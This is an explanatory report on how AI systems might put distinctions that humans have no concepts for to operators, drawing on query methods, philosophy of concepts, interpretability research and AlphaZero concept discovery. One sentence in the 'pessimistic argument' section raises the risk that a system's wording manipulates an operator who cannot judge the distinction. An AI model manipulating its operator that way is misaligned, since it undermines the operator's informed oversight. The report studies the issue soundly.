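# Communicating machine-discovered distinctions to people who lack the concepts

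## Questions an operator may be unable to understand

Instructions to an AI system are usually incomplete, and the obvious way to complete them is for the system to ask. A program ordering white paint can ask which white, and the customer can point to a shade because they can see how the shades differ. A system that has found regularities nobody else has noticed may face a harder case, in which its instructions have two readings that differ only in something no human has a concept for. People may be unable to answer a question about that difference, and it is unclear what the system should do if nobody can.

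The *operator* here is the person who gives a system its task and answers its questions. A *query* is a question the system sends the operator before acting. A *concept* is the ability to sort cases by some feature and to use that sorting in reasoning or action. For example, someone who can tell rusty bolts from clean ones and throws out the rusty ones has the concept of rust. A *concept gap* is a difference that the system represents but the operator has no concept for.

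### The tank classifier

The usual illustration of a task with two readings is a story about tanks. An army wants a program that spots enemy tanks in a forest, so its researchers train a neural network on photographs of forests with and without tanks. The network sorts them perfectly. Then somebody notices that the photographer took every tank picture on a sunny day and every empty-forest picture on a cloudy one. The network has learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

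The story is a fable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects retellings dating back to 1992, found that they contradict each other on nearly everything. In some, the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. In some, the tanks were photographed under clouds and the empty forest in sun, and in one, the network relies on the angle of the shadows. The story probably grew out of a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, raised at a conference in the 1960s about some early neural-network research. The essay concludes that the underlying problem is real but that the story exaggerates it.

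The tank example still illustrates the problem. Arbital, a site that hosted explanations of AI alignment problems, uses it in *Identifying ambiguous inductions* to introduce *inductive ambiguity*, which occurs when more than one plausible concept fits the examples or instructions that the operator gave. Each concept that fits is a *candidate reading*. The photographs have at least three: tanks, sunny weather and brightness. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed inductive ambiguity among eight problems that they wanted researchers to work on. The aim is a system that notices the ambiguity by itself and asks the user only when necessary.

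The system must ask the right question as well as notice the ambiguity, and one natural way of asking fails. Suppose the network separates the tank pictures from the others by brightness, the simplest concept that works, and generates borderline cases to find the threshold. Because it tests only brightness, these cases are fields of random pixels at middling levels of light. The user labels the grey static "not tanks", and gives slightly lighter static the same label. The network then counts only strongly lit pictures as tanks. Arbital uses this example to distinguish finding exactly where a boundary lies from noticing that there is more than one idea of what the boundary is. The user's labels were all true, but the user never learned that brightness was at issue, and labelling more static would not have revealed it.

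People can usually clear up this kind of ambiguity in a few seconds. Someone looks at the photographs and asks, "Do you mean the tanks or the weather?" If the question is hard to put into words, an example that separates the two readings also works. In the version that Taylor and colleagues tell, the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and the American tanks under cloud, so the system shows the user an American tank on a sunny day. The user labels it "American", which rules out brightness as the intended distinction. The user only needs to have the intended concept and see whether it applies to the picture, and doesn't need to think about brightness at all.

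### Twenty alloys

The tank story contains no concept gap, because everybody knows what brightness is, but a constructed example can supply one. An engineer gives a system the data on 20 alloys that she has approved for bridge cables and asks it to find other suitable ones. The system screens 1,000 new candidates and finds that two readings fit all 20 of her alloys. The 20 share a microstructural pattern, an arrangement of the tiny crystals inside the metal, which no metallurgist has named or learned to pick out. On one reading the pattern is part of what makes an alloy suitable, and on the other it is a coincidence, like the sunshine in the tank story. The two readings classify 940 of the candidates the same way. The 60 that they classify differently make up the *region of disagreement*.

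The system has no word to use, so it tries a contrasting example. It shows the engineer one of the 60, with its strength, corrosion resistance, price and a microscope photograph, and asks whether she would approve it. She finds nothing wrong and says yes. That is the right answer if the pattern is a coincidence. But if the pattern is what keeps a cable from cracking in its fortieth year, which she cares about a great deal, she would see the same data and still say yes. Her answer is the same either way, so the system learns nothing from it, whereas the example of the American tank in the sun worked because the user could see that the tank was American.

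An answer is *informed* when the operator knows what she is choosing between and her choice depends on that knowledge. She may know because she has the concept that separates the readings, or because somebody has explained the difference in other terms she already understands. An uninformed answer may still be correct by chance.

*Querying the User*, a section of an AI textbook on artint.info, describes a milder form of this problem, in which users do not know what is relevant or what vocabulary to use. It suggests specifying what each symbol means, or showing a screen on which the user clicks whatever is true. Both help a user who has the concept but does not know the word for it, whereas the engineer does not yet have the concept.

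### What current methods assume about the person answering

Most research on clarifying questions starts from information theory. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives an ambiguous task and writes a sample of solutions that all fit it. It also writes several candidate questions and works out the answer to each question under each solution. It then asks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, the drop in uncertainty about the right solution, averaged over the possible answers. If all the solutions are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them into equal halves. In a guessing game about animals, this method did better than telling the model to think of a good question.

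By that standard, asking the engineer about the pattern is an excellent query. The answer should distinguish between two equally likely readings and so provide one bit of information, the most that any yes-or-no answer can.

Kobalczyk and colleagues assume an oracle that can always truthfully answer any question about a given solution. In a footnote they acknowledge that humans may answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but they treat this as random noise and leave it out of the model for simplicity. They add that other approaches might penalise questions whose answers are likely to be uncertain. Their experiments could not have exposed the problem with this assumption, because no human took part. A second language model, which knew the animal, gave the answers in the animal game, and the answers in the programming tests came from running the correct program.

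Work from 2026 follows the same pattern. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model to ask for clarification when a question is underspecified, for example when a user wants a figure from a financial table but does not give the year. It asked on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, a large improvement on prompting. The simulated user was GPT-4o with the true intention written into its prompt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, also weigh the stakes of a mistake against the burden on the user, so their system asks more before a medical diagnosis than before a guess at an animal. The model predicts the user's reply by assuming that a given intention is the true one. The burden includes only time and effort, and the system gives no special treatment to questions the user cannot understand.

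Assuming that the user knows the missing detail is reasonable for the tasks these methods serve, since people do know, for example, which year they meant. The assumption fails only when the user could not have supplied the detail.

### How much an answer is worth

An older method from robotics does take the answerer's limits into account. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, consider a robot that learns someone's preferences by showing two movements and asking which is better. To find the right speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, a popular method cuts the range down the middle and asks about 4.9 against 5.1. On paper this rules out the most hypotheses. In practice nobody can tell the two apart. Their alternative picks the question with the highest value of

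information = (the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say) − (the person's own uncertainty when answering).

Apply this to two readings that a system thinks equally likely, with an operator who picks the right one with probability *p*, whichever it is. The system's uncertainty about her answer is one bit. Her own contribution to that uncertainty is the entropy H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). So her answer is worth

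1 − H(*p*) bits.

An operator who is always right gives the full bit. At *p* = 0.95 the answer gives about 0.71 bits, at 0.75 only about 0.19, and at 0.5 nothing. The formula gives the same value for an operator who is right 5% of the time as for one who is right 95% of the time, provided the system knows how often she is right, because it can do the opposite of what she says. An answer is informative only if it varies with the truth. The engineer who approves whatever looks good on the data sheet is right half the time, and her answer gives no information because it does not vary with the truth.

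A system that treats its operator as an oracle will wrongly count her "yes" as a full bit of information and permanently rule out one of the two readings. It will then classify all 60 disputed alloys with complete confidence. Because the readings disagree on every one, it has an even chance of getting all 60 wrong. Not asking would have been better, because the system would still have treated both readings as possible.

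Bıyık and colleagues avoid that error. In their method, a question with indistinguishable options gets the lowest score, and the robot stops asking once the cost of the best remaining question exceeds its value. Their users found the questions easier, and the robot learned faster. But the robot could always ask an easier question. If 4.9 and 5.1 are too close to compare, it can try 2 and 8. There is no easier question about the alloys as long as the two readings differ only in a feature the engineer cannot perceive. A system that estimated her abilities accurately would be right not to ask, but this would leave open what to do with the 60.

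### Asking again

The usual way to handle unreliable answers is to collect several and take the majority. If each answer has a 0.75 probability of being right and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time with three answers and about 97% with eleven.

That calculation depends on the judgments being independent. The engineer's error comes from what she cannot see, so she would make it again tomorrow. Her colleagues are likely to make it too, because they learned from the same textbooks and use the same microscopes. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives the extreme case, in which all voters vote alike and are right with probability *p*. The majority is then also right with probability *p*, however many voters there are.

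Something similar happens in practice. Mazumdar and Saha (2017), in *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, studied crowdsourcing, where many paid workers answer small questions such as whether two database records describe the same thing. In their model, repeating a question always returns the same answer, right or wrong. They chose this model because taking a majority vote sometimes increased the errors in several real datasets. *Clustering Via Crowdsourcing* (2016) cites earlier reports that re-asking cut errors by only about 20%, and suggests this is because workers often look the answer up in the same place.

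Even weak dependence between voters greatly reduces the benefit of a large group. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that when the correlation between voters is 0.1, the vote of a thousand is no more stable than that of about ten independent voters. If a shared influence only adds noise, the group still improves as it grows, but more slowly. But if the influence can push the whole group below chance, the error rate has a floor that no number of extra voters can get below. A blind spot common to all metallurgists would push them below chance in the cases where the pattern matters.

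*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends collecting more samples when errors are random and asking different questions when they are systematic. A different question for the engineer would have to approach the pattern through something she understands, and there may be no such question.

### The pessimistic argument

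One can argue from this that some queries are useless however the system words them. The version below is this report's own reconstruction of that argument.

1. Capable systems will meet inductive ambiguities that turn on concepts their operators lack.
2. Operators cannot learn those concepts in the time available.
3. Nobody can restate the difference in terms that the operators already have.
4. An operator who has neither learned the concept nor heard the difference restated cannot give an informed answer.

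It follows that some of the questions a capable system has reason to ask will get no informed answer.

The closest earlier work is *User querying*, a short article that lists what can go wrong when an AI checks with its user whether something is bad. One worry is that the details may be "so inscrutable as to be impenetrable". Its example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, trying to explain to a human why a move is bad, or a Go professional trying to explain it to an amateur. The user can then only trust the system blindly, and the article concludes that one might as well tell the system to avoid everything potentially bad and skip the pointless check. Another worry is that the system's way of communicating might end up manipulating the user. That danger is greater than usual here, because an operator who cannot grasp the distinction has little to judge by except the wording, which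 the system chooses.

The argument is open to attack because amateurs like the one in that example do become stronger players. Experiments can test how much people can learn about a machine's concepts, and how fast. One such experiment involved four chess grandmasters and AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. The words "in the time available" also matter, because a month of lessons might be worthwhile before building a bridge but not before answering an email.

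Everyday cases count against the claim about restating. Patients choose between drugs without knowing any pharmacology, because a doctor can tell them that one causes drowsiness and the other costs more. If the system could report to the engineer that cables without the pattern are twice as likely to crack within forty years, she could choose well without ever learning what the pattern is. This works only if the difference has consequences that she understands and cares about, and the system can identify them.

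The fourth step is close to true by definition, but an uninformed answer can still be useful. An engineer with thirty years of handling steel might have a feeling about certain alloys that she cannot explain but that is right 75% of the time. Her answer would be uninformed but still worth 0.19 bits. So even if every step holds, the argument shows only that the system cannot treat the reply as a decision by someone who knew what was at stake, not that asking is always worthless.

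The first step remains, and the alloy example only assumes it. A system could also limit itself to cases where its readings agree, which would settle 940 of the example's 1,000 candidates without a query. How much the other 60 matter depends on how often real systems come to rely on distinctions that people lack, and on what counts as lacking one.

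## What it is to lack a concept, and how often machines use concepts people lack

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that capable systems will encounter ambiguities that depend on concepts their operators lack. This is obviously true in a loose sense, since everybody lacks many concepts, but often a sentence is enough to explain one. The claim is a problem for the operator only if the missing concept is hard to explain to her, which depends on why she lacks it.

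### Four kinds of gap

Most people have never thought about whole numbers whose digits add up to a prime. 23 is one, because 2 + 3 = 5, and 24 is not. English has no word for these numbers, but the definition fits on one line, and anyone who knows what a prime is can use it to sort numbers. If a system's query depended on a distinction like this, the system could state the definition.

Other definitions are too long to use. Suppose a rule sorts alloys by 20 yes-or-no features and gives each combination of features its own yes-or-no verdict. Written out, the rule is a table of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, which would take 12 days to read at one row per second. The engineer couldn't use it even if every row were in plain English. Most such rules can't be shortened much. The verdicts form a string of *N* = 2²⁰ bits, and fewer than 2^(*N*−9) strings are at least ten bits shorter than that, so fewer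 than one such rule in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than its table. This counts all possible rules equally, whereas training tends to favour simple ones, so it shows that unmanageably long concepts are possible, not that they are common.

A third kind of concept has no useful definition, but people can learn it from examples. Anyone can pick their sister out of a crowd. A stranger couldn't do it as well from any description, but might from a few photographs. People can have a concept like this without knowing much about what they are responding to. The psychologist Jean Mandler had presumably been recognising faces all her life, but she told a symposium in 2005 that she was over 50 before she noticed that people's eyes are level with their ears (transcript in Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*).

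Finally, a distinction may depend on something people cannot perceive or remember. Some flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see but humans can't. A person shown a hundred marked petals and a hundred unmarked ones couldn't learn to tell them apart by eye, because they look the same, but an ultraviolet camera would make the markings visible. Similarly, a fraud detector might flag a payment because it doesn't fit the pattern of 40,000 earlier ones. No clerk can keep that many payments in mind, but a good chart might show the clerk what is odd about this one.

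The alloy pattern could be any of these. We have assumed only that no metallurgist has yet named it or learned to pick it out. Perhaps the crystals near the surface all lean the same way, and one sentence would explain it. Perhaps the pattern is a score computed from several thousand measurements. It might be a look that a metallurgist would learn to recognize in an afternoon with labelled photographs, or it might lie in how the crystals pack together in three dimensions, which a photograph of a flat surface doesn't capture. Until somebody tries to explain, teach or display the pattern, the engineer's failure to see it is weak evidence that she never could.

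### Whether anyone can learn a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1970s that nobody can learn any new concept, and he restated the argument at the symposium where Mandler spoke. In his original version, learning a concept means forming hypotheses and testing them. Nobody can learn basic concepts, the ones that don't break down into simpler ones, that way, because they need those concepts to state the hypotheses. Most concepts are basic, so he concluded that people do not learn most of their concepts.

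Critics mostly objected to the last step, so Fodor offered a version without it. He argued that anyone who can think about a property has the concept of it, and that testing a hypothesis about a property requires thinking about it. To learn that a bachelor is an unmarried man, a child has to think about unmarried men, and a child who can do that already has the concept of a bachelor.

If Fodor is right, an engineer who tests the guess "the good alloys are the ones with this pattern" must already be able to think about the pattern, so she cannot learn it by guessing and checking. But the same goes for "kangaroo" and "carburettor", which people do acquire. Fodor himself pointed out that a concept nobody learns need not be innate either. Experience might trigger it without any hypothesis, as when some young animals imprint on a parent. A permanent gap would follow from his argument only with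 two further assumptions, that humans can acquire concepts only from a fixed stock and that the pattern isn't in it. The argument supports neither assumption, and a stock large enough to include carburettors could easily include a pattern in metal.

Fodor also thought psychologists were wrong to identify having a concept with being able to sort things by it, because people can think about things they cannot sort. On his view, the engineer might be able to think about the pattern as "whatever the system is picking up on" without being able to recognise any instance of it. That would be little use to her in answering the query, because she would know there was a pattern but not whether she wanted it in her bridge.

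Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, agrees with Fodor that most everyday concepts don't break down into simpler ones. But she denies that all learning is hypothesis testing and that new concepts have to be built by logically combining old ones. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) gives the example of indigo buntings, which migrate by the stars. A nestling finds north by registering which part of the night sky stays still while the rest turns around it. When researchers made the sky in a planetarium turn around an arbitrary point, the birds later steered by that point. They had acquired a new representation without choosing between rival hypotheses.

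Carey thinks people acquire many concepts easily. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can immediately form a concept of that kind of animal. They don't need a definition, because they already have a general idea of what a kind of animal is, and the new concept fits it.

Other concepts don't fit into the set of concepts a learner already has. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, describes how children get from a single notion of heaviness to separate notions of weight and density. Many children insist that a small piece of styrofoam weighs nothing. If a teacher tells them that density is weight divided by volume, they can repeat the formula, but they have only one concept for the words "weight" and "density", so at first the words are placeholders. The lessons Carey describes gradually give the words separate meanings. Children who say that a grain of rice weighs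 0 grams have to explain why 50 grains weigh something. They weigh a fingerprint on a sensitive balance. They work with drawings of boxes that contain dots, where the number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight and the dots per box for density. By the end they can work out a rule for which things float, which they could not have stated at the start. Carey calls this process *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

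Bootstrapping is slow and often fails. Carey reports that half of the students who take the SAT, an American college admissions test, do not understand fractions and decimals, and that a large proportion of secondary school students never properly separate weight from density. Kepler, Darwin and Maxwell each took years to develop the new concepts in their theories.

If Carey is right, an operator can acquire a concept that she couldn't express by combining the ones she has, but she may not manage it in time to answer the system. Learning the concept might take minutes if it fits a scheme she already has. Otherwise she needs something like the rice and the boxes, which somebody has to invent. Carey's teachers understood density and knew roughly how children think about heaviness. For a machine's concept, there may be nobody who understands both the concept and how the operator thinks. All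 of Carey's cases of bootstrapping also end in a concept that some human formed, so they are no evidence about concepts that no human has formed.

### Whether a machine's concepts could be wholly alien

Carey describes some pairs of conceptual systems as *locally incommensurable*, which means that neither can express the beliefs of the other. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) gave the best-known argument against taking this idea to its extreme, a language wholly untranslatable into ours. He argued that the sentences of such a language would have to be largely true but impossible for us to translate. But he thought that we cannot understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from translating it. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and to state that condition is to translate the German. He also argued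 that nobody can work out what a speaker means without assuming that the speaker is right about most things, so anyone who interprets a stranger will find a great deal of agreement.

Davidson accepted that one language may contain a simple term that no term in another matches. He thought people can make sense of such small gaps because so much around them does translate. He objected that writers who claimed vast differences between languages then described those differences in English.

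If Davidson's argument works, we could not recognise a system as having concepts if all of its concepts were foreign to us. The alloy example is much less extreme. The engineer and the system agree about what an alloy is, about strength and price, and about 940 of the 1,000 candidates, and they differ over one pattern. Davidson's argument doesn't rule out a local gap like this, or guarantee that anyone can explain the pattern by Friday. It also concerns speakers with beliefs and sentences, and it is doubtful how far it applies to the numbers inside a network. Even for speakers, the argument is disputed. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to build counterexamples and concludes that the argument rests on an equivocation. This dispute hardly matters for the alloys, because both sides can accept local gaps.

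### Two overlapping circles

Philosophy therefore allows for conceptual gaps between people and machines but doesn't settle how many there are. The usual picture comes from the AI researcher Been Kim, who in 2022 drew two overlapping circles, *H* for the concepts humans have and *M* for the concepts machines have. *H* − *M* contains the concepts only humans have, and *M* − *H*, the source of concept gaps, contains those only machines have.

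Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different sets of concepts, which partly overlap. Their best-known example is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts. They suggest that the program had recognised some general pattern that no human had thought of and that nobody yet understands. They also expect that many of the concepts people and machines seem to share are only similar. For instance, a network may have something like the concept of a positive or negative tone but draw the line between them in a different place than people do.

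Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as systems outperform people, since by definition we do not know how to do what we cannot do. They are answering the objection that larger models might come to share all our concepts, given that language models have already gone from barely coherent paragraphs to good poetry and working code. Their argument is plausible, but superhuman performance can come from speed and memory as well as from new concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any human but has no concept of multiplication that we lack, and a chess engine may find a surprising move because it looked at far more positions.

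Hewitt and colleagues partly concede another objection, that existing words are enough. They accept that it may be possible to describe any machine concept in ordinary language, though the description would be long and cumbersome. That would make *M* − *H* less of a barrier than the diagram suggests, although the table with a million rows shows how long such a description can be.

### Features people cannot see

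The clearest evidence that *M* − *H* is not empty comes from image recognition. Researchers had known for years that a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice could make a network mistake a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) suspected that the network was responding to something real, though many had considered such mistakes a glitch. They altered training photographs in this way and gave each one the label that the fooled network had given it. To a person, the pictures looked wrongly labelled, with dogs marked "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In the stricter version of the experiment, it got about 44% right, where guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. The visible content of the training pictures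 pointed to the wrong answers, so the network must have learned from faint patterns that people don't see but that do go with cats and dogs.

Later work has made these patterns look less like hidden knowledge about animals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the patterns lose most of their usefulness for networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. People can also detect them to some extent. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when neither picture looked anything like a cat.

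This gap is real, but it need not stop an operator from answering a system's questions. Suppose a system can't tell whether "cat" means animals that look like cats or pictures that contain the faint cat pattern. It can show her a photograph of a dog, altered to contain the pattern. When she says "dog", she resolves the ambiguity, even though she will never perceive the pattern. As with the American tank in the sun, she needs only the concept she intended. The alloys are a harder case because the missing concept may be part of what the engineer wants. A system can have thousands of concepts that its operator lacks and still ask only questions she can answer, as long as those concepts appear only in interpretations she would reject.

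### Human concepts inside networks

A good deal of evidence suggests that networks contain many of the concepts people have. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) tested whether they could identify standard chess concepts in the program's internal activity. They found many, including concepts about king safety. This was striking because nobody had shown AlphaZero a human game. But the method finds only the concepts researchers think to look for. It shows that human and machine concepts overlap but leaves open what other concepts the machine has, so later researchers compared AlphaZero's games with human ones to look for those.

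Two studies of everyday objects have a similar limit, because they used objects that people already have names for and so were unlikely to reveal a distinction that nobody has drawn. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they extracted 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' choices. Most of these made sense to people, for example whether something is an animal or a food. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied much the same approach to an image-recognition network. They found that it relied more on visual properties and less on meaning than people do, which fits Hewitt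 and colleagues' suspicion about concepts that only seem to match.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the jumble researchers had long seen in individual neurons was mostly an illusion caused by weak tools and design flaws in early networks. A neuron is a small unit that outputs a single number, and a well-known one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, which leaves 2–4% that nobody yet understands. Many of the odd mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

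Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and on how weak a response one includes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tests descriptions of neurons more strictly. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron in ordinary language, and another model, given only that description, could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their output with values guessed from the descriptions. For strong firings, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. The remaining 27% is a rough measure of what the descriptions missed, though better descriptions might have recovered some of it.

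In November, Anthropic published supporting results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The connection is obvious from the neuron's output but would be hard to see from the inputs alone, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

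This is strong evidence against the idea that language models think mostly in alien terms, but weaker evidence about the systems in the pessimistic argument. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so one would expect them to pick up the concepts that people write with. A system that learned from measurements of metal had no such text to learn from. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also questions whether the results from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work, would hold for gibberish, attempts to trick the model, or invented patterns that the model has to work out on the spot. In those cases a model has the least reason to fall back on familiar concepts. The 2–4% of poles left unexplained would also amount to between 40,000 and 80,000 in a model with a million neurons, and therefore two million poles. Most of those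 probably have dull explanations that nobody has found yet, but a concept that people lack would also be among them.

### Named parts and unnamed combinations

Even if the leftover shrank to nothing and every neuron had a good name, the engineer might still be stuck. Every pixel in a digital photograph has a clear description, such as "the brightness at row 40, column 12", but no one learns what a person looks like from a list of those descriptions, because the face depends on how the pixels are arranged.

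Networks combine neurons in the same way. Suppose the alloy system uses 300 neurons to detect the pattern, and each represents something a metallurgist knows, like crystal size or nickel content. If the effect of each neuron depends on all the others, a full account has to include 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairwise interactions, plus any interactions among three or more. The engineer would understand every entry, but the definition would be too long to use, and she would be no closer to knowing what her 60 disputed alloys have in common.

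Researchers now disagree about how many neurons a real model needs at once. Tigges and colleagues found that they could silence the weakest 92% of the neurons they studied and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models of different sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed to process each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest version has so many more neurons. Reading out the names of the neurons it needs for a single token, at one per second, would take more than three days.

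That figure covers everything a model does to process a token, but a single distinction may depend on far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as it does parts identified by training a second network to break down the first. They also built a method for tracing the circuits of neurons that cause a given behaviour. Some combinations of neurons are also easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so someone looking through them could make a fair guess at what the fact was.

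They had an advantage over the engineer, though, because they already knew the facts. Knowing who wrote the fourth Gospel makes it easy to see why neurons for "John" and for scripture belong together. When no one has drawn a distinction before, there is nothing to check the combination against. In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected partly by description detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This hints that even for a concept as familiar as harm, some of what separates harmful text from harmless text lies outside the neurons that someone would pick by name.

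## Finding the distinction inside the system

Before anyone can teach the engineer to see the pattern in her alloys, someone has to find it among everything else the system represents, without a name to search for or labelled examples. The most thorough attempt at this comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts that seemed to be missing from human games, and four grandmasters got better at puzzles based on them.

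### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a chess position and produces a *policy*, which gives each possible move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates how the game will end. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these estimates to look ahead. It tries moves to which the policy gives high probabilities, along with the replies to them, gets the network's value for each position it reaches, and returns more often to moves that turn out well. This builds a tree that contains AlphaZero's preferred line of play and many others that it explored and rejected.

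The rejected lines make it possible to look for a concept that nobody has named. In one position from the paper, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king, and most players would continue with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Something about the positions along that line made it preferable. If the same thing appears in AlphaZero's preferred lines from other positions, it may be a concept.

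Schut and colleagues look for the distinction in the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes from a position. Layer 19, one of the two layers they concentrated on, produces 16,384 of them. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, which they represent as a *concept vector* v, a list of 16,384 weights. Multiplying each activation in the list z by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the position shows the concept.

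### The sparsest vector that fits

For each concept, the method solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations *t* moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for those *t* moves into a rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. As printed, these conditions also allow an all-zero vector, which is as sparse as possible but gives every position the same score. A usable version has to rule that out, for example by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 higher than the rejected one.

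Suppose a network had only two activations. After one move, they are (4, 5) in the chosen line and (2, 2) in the rejected line. The smallest vector that gives the chosen line a lead of 1 is (0, ⅓), which uses only the second activation because the lines differ most there. After two moves, the activations are (5, 2) in the chosen line and (3, 3) in the rejected line. Now (0, ⅓) gives the wrong order, scoring the chosen line ⅔ and the rejected line 1. The smallest vector that works at both steps is (½, 0). It scores the chosen line 2 and the rejected line 1 after one move, and 2.5 and 1.5 after two. The larger difference in the second activation after one move was a coincidence, which the second comparison revealed.

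AlphaZero may choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, in which case the inequality has to be reversed. Sometimes there is no real reason for the choice, so Schut and colleagues ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. They also add rejected lines that branch off later, which gives each vector more conditions to meet.

A line ten moves deep supplies only a few dozen conditions for 16,384 weights, so a vast number of vectors would meet them all, and the sparsest might capture only a quirk of one position. Schut and colleagues accept that some or many of their vectors capture only such quirks, and that others represent concepts people already have. They rely on later filters to remove both kinds.

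### Trying the method on known concepts

Nobody can compare a vector for an unknown concept with the right answer, so the researchers first tested the method on concepts that chess players already know. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes two checks. One measures how often the conditions hold in positions not used to find the vector, where a vector that had captured a quirk of the original positions would do badly. The other, *amplification*, adds the vector to the network's activations to see whether AlphaZero's play then shows more of the concept.

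Amplification can catch errors that the accuracy check misses. A vector might score the right positions highly because it tracks something that accompanies the concept, as sunshine accompanied the tanks. Adding such a vector to the activations would be less likely to change the play in the right way.

The accuracy check still works for an unknown concept, because it needs only some spare lines of play. Amplification becomes a much weaker check. It may change AlphaZero's move, but nobody can judge whether the new move shows more of a concept they don't have.

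### Where to look for something new

Schut and colleagues narrowed the search by using positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker one. They probably differ in something AlphaZero learned late, when it was already very strong.

To choose which layers to study, the researchers fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games and calculated the *rank* of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If one activation were always double another, the two would contribute only one direction. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, out of a possible 16,384. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The raw descriptions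 of the board had ranks of 728 and 730, so the difference in the two layers was not simply due to AlphaZero's positions being more varied.

At least 412 of the directions in AlphaZero's games at layer 19 are missing from the human sample, since 8,269 − 7,857 = 412. These can't be counted as 412 concepts, because a direction may be noise, a mixture of several concepts, or something that matters in a single odd position. The human games may also contain directions that AlphaZero's lack, which comparing the totals would not reveal. Even the activations for the human games come from AlphaZero's network, so they show how AlphaZero represents the positions people reach, not what the players were thinking. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

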